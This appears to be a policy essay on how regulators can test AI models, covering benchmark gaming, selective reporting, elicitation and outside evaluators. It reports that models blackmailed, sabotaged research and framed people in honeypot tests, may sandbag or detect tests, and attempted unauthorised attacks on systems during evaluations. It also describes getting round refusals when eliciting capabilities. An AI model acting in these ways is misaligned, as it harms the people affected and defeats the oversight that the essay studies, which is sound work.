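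*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three honeypot tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime). The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The rate fell only to 15 percent.

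They then had the model generate new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted those instructions before training. These transcripts contained more reasoning about why the harmful option was wrong, and the rate fell to about 3 percent.

In another dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a considered answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The dataset contains no honeypots, and the model never faces temptation or has to act.

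| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models appear equally safe on the honeypots. Anthropic also ran a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues call training against the test risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

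Anthropic's commercial models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained only two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the blackmail test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A regulator that relied on that test would have rated the two models about the same.

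Teaching principles also worked when the training material was even less like the test. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, none written to resemble the honeypots. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

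Comparing honeypots with advice doesn't fully isolate the effect of subject, because the two datasets also differ in quality. Claude rewrote every piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that step, the model took the harmful option in 19 percent of runs, hardly better than with no extra training. So training on advice doesn't work merely because the advice is unlike the test. Anthropic also conducted the audit itself, and nobody has shown that the result holds for other companies' models or for much larger ones.

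For regulators, the most important result is that training can produce a very low score on a safety benchmark without changing the model's wider behaviour. Somewhat reassuringly, the broader method needed 28 times less data than the narrow one, so a developer that knows this has little reason to choose the narrow method. A developer in a hurry may still try it first, as Anthropic did.

### Choosing which result to publish

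Developers usually finish with several versions of a model and have to pick one. Suppose a law allows a model to misbehave in at most 3 percent of 200 test scenarios, or six scenarios. A model that misbehaves 5 percent of the time in the long run has a 12 percent chance of passing. If its developer tests ten equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 73 percent.

Something like this happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons and found that the organisers let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025.

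To measure the advantage, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce the gap. If those margins are 95 percent ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level on average. A company has a wider range of scores to choose from when its versions differ, and two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but that conflict of interest hardly affects an experiment with identical copies.

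Private testing also gave companies more of the users' questions, which they could train on. Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on a test modelled on the leaderboard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on privately run tests, also warns that models can overfit to the formats and topics popular on Chatbot Arena.

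The leaderboard didn't require a company to test the model it released, either. Meta's entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the published results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was openly critical of Meta by then, but the mismatch on the leaderboard had come to light soon after the release.

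Singh and colleagues want the organisers to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three. A safety law could similarly require developers to report every official attempt and confirm that the released model has the same parameters as the tested one.

Picking the safest of ten versions is good practice if the versions differ in safety. To check this, a tester can run the chosen version again on fresh scenarios, because luck on the first set won't help it on the second. In the example with ten equally bad versions, the winner would have a 12 percent chance of passing again.

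### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming ability. It contains 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model reads a description of each bug and writes a fix, and hidden checks determine whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the test.

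Because the projects are public, developers' training data included the original repairs. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task in 15-turn conversations. All three models could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden checks required a particular parameter that wasn't in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, but it didn't estimate how many points this exposure had added to any model's score.

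Faulty marking lowered scores. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the checks rejected repairs that worked. Those 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the whole test, so if no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, and a few more points at that level could easily reflect a better memory of the answers.

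OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Within eight months, leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited that test too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80 percent, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least a tenth of the test. Lenient checks, which can pass an incomplete repair, could explain most of these passes. They were the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4 percent of the tasks.

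Leaked test items make a model look safer on a safety benchmark, because it can learn the expected answer to each scenario. On a dangerous-capability test they make it look more dangerous, so a developer that wants to avoid a trigger has a strong incentive to remove them. It has no such incentive to report checks that wrongly reject a working attack, since these keep the score down. A regulator therefore has to look for items with faulty checks itself or pay someone else to do it.

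### Safety benchmarks that follow general ability

A high safety score can mislead even when nobody has trained on the test, because some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this was among the benchmarks of the time. The term, adapted from "greenwashing", means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

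The researchers started with 26 chat models and their scores on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks. They combined each model's 12 results into a single capability score, choosing weights that captured as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71 percent). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison with training compute for the 21 models where they knew or could estimate it.

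| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33% | 34% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31% | −15% |
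| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were practically capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability and compute.

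If a law had set a minimum score on TruthfulQA, the high-compute models that a compute threshold covers would have passed most easily, even though they also had the most knowledge relevant to weapons. The strong negative figure for WMDP means that a danger trigger based on it would have picked out nearly the same models as a trigger based on general capability, though this doesn't make WMDP a bad test.

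The models behind these correlations ranged from one with half a billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model hundreds of times larger, and a range that wide tends to produce strong correlations. A regulator might learn more from the same benchmark when comparing a handful of similar frontier models. The researchers point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing meaningful would have one too. Users still benefit when a property improves along with capability, as when larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, but the developer can't claim that gain as the result of safety work.

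Later results suggest that developers can change some safety scores without building a larger model. Anthropic reduced the honeypot rate from 22 to 1 percent in the same model using a few million tokens of advice. A score that can change this way avoids the problem Ren and colleagues described, in which safety scores track general capability, but their study offers no safeguard against training on the test. A regulator therefore has to check both whether a benchmark is independent of general capability and whether it is easy to game.

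### Low scores and weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. Poor elicitation gives a low score on a dangerous-capability test. A tester can allow too few tokens, provide poor tools, stop after one attempt or leave the model's refusals switched on. A small token budget alone can keep a model below a trigger.

Testers can easily mistake refusals for inability. Suppose a model could solve 70 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses to try 40 of them, chosen roughly at random. It would score about 42, below a trigger set at 50, yet anyone who found a way around the refusals would have a model that scores 70. If the model's parameters are public, people can train it to stop refusing.

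Testers also update the software that connects the model to the task. Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its own software in February 2026, so scores from January and March may differ even for the same model. A developer could exploit this by running its tests for dangerous capabilities on old software while giving customers the latest version.

Models may also detect a test, or perform below their real ability, so a low score can mislead even when the testers make an honest effort.

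### Moonshot's cut to hacking ability

A developer can also lower a danger score by making the model less able to do harm. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights for anyone to download. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

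Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the post-training. The company traced this improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

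Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 percent.

This comparison is much better evidence than a low score alone. Moonshot gave the same test to two versions that differed in their training data, so weak elicitation can't easily explain the gap. A developer that had only under-tested its model would have no reason to publish a figure as high as 81 percent.

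However, the reduction is small. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had scored 33 percent. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from K3, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. The released model fails on twice as many tasks as the other version (19 percent instead of 9.5), but an attacker can partly make up for this by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would succeed in 43 percent of single attempts and the other version in 54 percent. Four or five attempts with the released model would then do about as well as three with the other. In practice, some tasks may stay out of reach no matter how often the attacker tries.

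A reviewer would also want to know how many tasks the test had. The two percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, with one version solving 19 and the other 17, in which case the gap could well be luck. They also fit much larger tests, where luck couldn't explain the gap.

Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and outsiders couldn't check the result when it was announced because Moonshot hadn't yet released the model's parameters. AISI has since tested the released model on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest network.

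K3 was well behind the leading models in an earlier joint British and American government test, published by NIST, the American standards agency. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The old and new networks aren't directly comparable, but K3.1 Pro is clearly still a strong hacking model. AISI estimates that open-weight models are about as far behind the closed frontier as they were in July. The removal may still have worked, since the gap might have narrowed without it. AISI could only have isolated the effect by testing the unreleased version as well.

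The reduction may also not last, because anyone who downloads the model can train it on security material, much of which is public. The right check would be the kind of fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss-120b. If a small amount of training restored the missing 9.5 points, a regulator should judge the model by the higher score.

If a law had covered models that scored above 85 percent on this test, the removal would have exempted Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. The reduction would have been real and the developer honest, but the public would have faced almost the same danger as before. A legislature can limit this problem by placing some lighter duties on models just below the threshold, so that a small reduction doesn't free a developer from every duty.

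### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful because they let people compare models on equal terms, which a developer's description of its own safety work does not. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new run of current models for the official SWE-bench leaderboard because the results did not come from the developers. The organisers ran every model with the same simple software. Leaked answers may have inflated all the scores, but no developer had an advantage from better software or a larger budget for prompts.

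Benchmarks are also cheap enough for a regulator to run a few hundred scenarios on every new version of a model, whereas a trial with human participants might be possible once a year. Repeated benchmarks can reveal a sudden change, which makes them useful even if they can't certify that a model is safe.

Benchmarks sometimes help developers find or fix problems. Anthropic's honeypots exposed a gap in its training, which at the time of Claude 4 was almost entirely ordinary chat, with hardly any examples of a model using tools on its own. The company changed its methods, and later models improved on the wider audit as well as on the honeypots. Moonshot noticed the growth in Kimi's hacking ability only because it was measuring that ability. Kutasov and colleagues consider even training directly on the test sensible for a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak, where the tested cases are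 more or less the whole problem.

A benchmark is most informative before developers start trying to score well on it. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal when it was new. A legislature that writes a benchmark into law should therefore expect to replace it, and should avoid naming a fixed set of published questions that developers can train on for years.

### How a reviewer can test a score

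Suppose a law allows a model to misbehave in at most 5 percent of runs on a published safety benchmark. A developer reports that its new version has cut the rate from 20 percent to 2 percent.

The reviewer should first run both the old and new versions on a held-out test of the same kind, using scenarios the developer has never seen. Testing the old version shows whether the new scenarios are easier or harder than the published ones. If the old version misbehaves in 21 percent of runs and the new one in 4 percent, most of the improvement is real for scenarios of this type. That result doesn't prove that the model meets the 5 percent limit, because eight failures in 200 runs (4 percent) are consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 8 percent. Even zero failures would rule out only rates above roughly 1.5 percent.

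The reviewer can next test neighbouring behaviours, which the benchmark doesn't cover but a real improvement should affect. Small changes to the scenario are an easy place to start. On one of Anthropic's honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The reviewer can then try different temptations, such as hiding a mistake from a supervisor or ignoring a limit on spending. If the rate on these falls only from 18 to 17 percent, the developer has fixed little beyond the benchmark's scenarios, and the reported 2 percent is almost useless for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere. For a danger test, the reviewer looks at related skills, as AISI did when it tested whole networks after Moonshot had reported on single software flaws.

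The reviewer should also ask what changed in training between the two versions. The developer can list the datasets it added, explain how it made them and share samples. A sudden gain would be explained by training on thousands of scenarios that closely resemble the benchmark, or by picking the highest scorer from 30 candidate versions. The most convincing answer is a comparison like Moonshot's, in which the developer trains the model with and without the change and gives both versions the same tests. This is expensive for a full training run but affordable for a fine-tuning dataset of a few million tokens. A developer that claims to have reduced a dangerous skill should also try to train it back in and report how much data that took.

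For a low danger score, the developer has to state its elicitation effort:

- which version it tested, and whether refusals and other safeguards were off
- the token budget, the number of attempts and the tools
- any fine-tuning meant to bring the skill out
- how many people worked on the test, and for how long
- whether the score was still rising when they stopped

A reviewer can compare the set-up for a developer's danger test with the one it used for its launch benchmarks. Maier notes that Moonshot ran Kimi's launch benchmarks at maximum reasoning effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming software. A company that takes such care to show how well its model writes programs should be at least as careful when testing how well it attacks them. If the danger test used a smaller budget or simpler software than the launch benchmarks, the reviewer can ask the developer to repeat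 it with the better set-up. Until the developer provides that result, the reviewer should record the model's dangerous ability as unknown, not low.

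## Deciding who runs the tests

A held-out test protects against gaming only if someone other than the developer holds it. The outside tester also needs access to the model, and perhaps to unreleased versions and training records. In most places, the developer can still refuse that access.

### Four arrangements

A developer can test its own model, hire an evaluator, or let an outside body work inside the company. A regulator can also write the tests and keep them secret. The table shows the usual terms, though contracts and statutes vary.

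| | Developer tests itself | Developer hires an evaluator | Outside body works inside the company | Regulator holds the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the items | Developer | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Outside body | Regulator |
| Who sees them | Developer | Evaluator, and the developer if the model runs on its servers | Usually both | Regulator, and the developer if the model runs on its servers |
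| Access to the model | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Internal tools and records, except those the company withholds | Whatever a law or agreement provides |
| Who can publish | Developer | Evaluator, often only with the developer's consent | Outside body, after the company's redactions | Regulator, within confidentiality rules |

If an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer could store the questions and train on them later. A regulator can make the developer promise to delete the questions, or it can run the model on its own computers. Using its own computers protects the test better, but the regulator then holds a copy of the parameters that somebody could steal.

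### Outside review of a developer's own tests

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other later evidence supported it. But the same survey might have missed this risk in a more dangerous model.

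METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, agrees that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

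The public statement was accurate for a figure of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed how close that was to the threshold. A developer that tests its own model and writes up the result can make a narrow margin sound comfortable without saying anything false. METR could point this out only because Anthropic had shown it the private version.

A hired evaluator can also catch such things, but if it finds too much, it may lose the next contract to an evaluator that finds less. This could become a problem for the yearly audits that Illinois will require.

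### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work under these terms. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

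METR had already begun a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic showed METR internal measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute by area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR reviewed these records but did not test the models themselves. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

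Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence outsiders can examine is even less conclusive.

| Public evidence from benchmark scores | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's own index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
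| Same index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's progress would hardly have accelerated at 1.1 times, while at 2.9 times the company would make nearly three years of its former progress in one. METR had other evidence for its figure of 2, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

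Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It said it had removed details that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since competitors would want to know which methods work best. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

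A regulator could do little with the published, redacted report. If it imposed duties because Anthropic's research had accelerated, and Anthropic objected, the regulator would have to defend its conclusion without the main evidence for it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a call for Congress to subpoena the company. A statute could make a subpoena unnecessary by giving the regulator the full report in confidence, while the public receives the redacted version.

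Others doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the people it reviews, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

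METR's published findings don't suggest that these ties have made it timid. It called the February report's evidence inadequate, and after Gyges wrote, it disputed Anthropic's judgement about the early warning threshold. Revocable access is a harder problem, because even the most independent evaluator can't report on a company that has withdrawn its access. Bank supervisors don't face this problem, since a bank can't end its own supervision.

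Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI auditor often has to invent a standard before checking anything against it, whereas a financial auditor can use an existing accounting standard. That favours basing triggers on narrow, measurable claims first, such as a score on a hacking test at a stated budget, before asking auditors to certify that a model is safe.

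### The EU's power to test

The EU's AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this to check compliance when a provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model classified as posing them. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

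Read literally, the Commission's power to investigate systemic risks covers only models that already count as systemic-risk models. For a suspicious model just below the compute threshold, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have to ask for documents first, or test the released product as any customer can. It could argue that a model with high-impact capabilities is a systemic-risk model whatever its compute, but an evaluation under this power would be the best way to find out whether the model has those capabilities.

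An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how evaluations work. Its provisions include the technical means of access, the selection of independent experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that an earlier draft provided for access to a model's programming interface, weights and source code. Access to the weights would help most, because the office could then fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as a determined attacker would.

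*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began. If those staff did nothing else, they could carry out about 14 reviews the size of METR's at once, which seems enough for the few companies at the frontier. They would have much less time for reviews if they also had to build new tests for hacking, biology and loss of control.

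So far the office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The reports of these requests and of the Commission's investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention an evaluation under Article 92.

Some European politicians want the AI Office to be more active. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI also informed the AI Office directly, but even if it did, the EU depended on the company to disclose the break-in.

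### A state test from start to finish

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 gives an unusually full account of a government test in which two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network.

AISI built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows domains for office work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors for attacks. Unlike in its earlier test networks, AISI did not deliberately plant a way into this one.

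The models started on a computer with ordinary hacking tools and a network connection, but no passwords. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator, which would give them control of its Windows machines. AISI told them only this goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that, because the models' safeguards were off, the results measure ability and not what a customer could get the public product to do.

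| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Failed every attempt | Solved all 11 completed runs | Solved all 12 runs |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The run counts come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 78 percent, so luck can't explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. The 23 successful runs would have cost about $6,700 at the median prices. Experts took five months to build the network, so staff were the main expense of this test.

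The setup error that AISI disclosed was a misconfigured router, which let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they can reach its internal systems, but weaker evidence that they can reach those systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so if the router was also misconfigured during its test, the error alone didn't make the test easy.

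The network was also easier to attack than a real target in other ways. No human defenders were watching, the software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual. On the other hand, Zorz notes that AISI thinks better software around the models, a bigger budget or a human partner could have improved the models' results.

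For research, disclosing the error is enough. If a law had used this test as a trigger, OpenAI could have contested the result because of the router, and a court might well have agreed. AISI would have had to correct the fault and repeat the runs, which would take several days and cost a few thousand dollars at these prices. A statute should allow time for that. It should also require the tester to give the developer the set-up details it needs to find such faults, but not the test items themselves if the regulator plans to reuse them.

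### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American government also tests models, but it hasn't published its terms. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this arrangement as licensing in practice.

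That description seems right, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best models for 19 days will hesitate to decline a voluntary test. But applicants for a normal license know what they have to show and can appeal, while developers here have no public standard to meet. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

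The test items have to stay secret, but the rest of the framework doesn't. The government could publish which kinds of danger it tests for, what access it needs, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge it. AISI's report described its goal, budget and mistakes, but a developer that read it would still have to build a model that could break into the next network. Without details of the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the June withdrawal was a sensible precaution or an arbitrary one.

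The 30-day period also limits what the government can learn. Government testers can run existing tests in that time, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days, but they can't build a new test for an unexpected ability or repeat METR's eleven-week review. To prepare, they need access during training or at least a warning about what is coming.

### What a regulator gains by holding the tests

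A developer can't train on test items it has never seen. If the regulator counts every attempt, the developer also can't run the regulator's test on 30 versions of a model and report only the best result. And if the regulator uses the same budget, tools and scoring for everyone, a developer can't lower its danger score by putting less effort into testing than its competitors do.

Keeping the items secret doesn't stop a developer from training on similar cases, as Anthropic did with its honeypots. The developer may also learn about the items from its scores. If the regulator returns an exact score after each try, the developer can keep only the changes that raise it, until the model fits the hidden test fairly well. The regulator can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail and limiting the number of tries.

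A regulator can check for leaks by replacing some of its test scenarios. Suppose it has 200 safety scenarios and replaces 50 before each round. If a model behaves well in 90 percent of the 150 old scenarios but only 70 percent of the 50 new ones, chance would produce a gap that large well under 1 percent of the time. The new scenarios might be harder, so the regulator should also run both sets on an older model that couldn't have learned the old scenarios. If that model does equally well on both sets, the developer of the newer model has probably seen the old scenarios.

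Outside evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. An agency that held every developer's hidden tests, let alone their model weights, would attract more capable attackers.

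Hidden tests become too easy as models improve, even if nobody leaks them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated network. AISI then built a series of harder networks with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the new models completed the hardest one the first time AISI tested them on it. Regulators would need a permanent team developing the next test while they use the current one.

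Few people can do this work, and they often move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon while helping AISI and the EU's AI Office. Two contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues have since joined Anthropic and California's emergency services office, respectively, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would leave a regulator very short of expertise, so it is probably more realistic to require people to disclose their connections and ban them from holding shares.

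Even a well-staffed regulator depends on the developer to supply a version of the model with its safeguards off, and a dishonest company could supply a slightly weaker copy. For a released model, the regulator can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested parameters with one of the released parameters. An internal model has no public version, so the regulator would have to check company records or place someone inside the company.

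Tests can also cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in was one of several recent incidents in which models attacked real systems during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a safer test that AISI ran before the model's release. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, including the results of every command, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real computer. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. However, a simulated computer may behave differently from a real one, especially in a long attack that depends on small technical details.

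Finally, a test covers only what its designers chose. Zero Energy measured one narrow goal on one kind of network, and a model that failed it could still help a novice with a biological weapon. As with a power to name models, a government can also misuse a test politically, by delaying a company it dislikes or passing one it wants to help. Published criteria, a written decision and a right of appeal would make that harder.

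### Mandatory testing and who may do it

California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). The American proposals differ on who should choose the evaluators and what a government can do with their findings. Anthropic and other companies have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge lets each company set the terms.

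| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1 | Anthropic's draft federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Leaked October 2026, under revision |
| Who examines large developers | Independent auditor, yearly | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company | Outside evaluators, who need no licence |
| Power over a dangerous model | Fines for breaking the law's duties | Emergency orders | Government can block it only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

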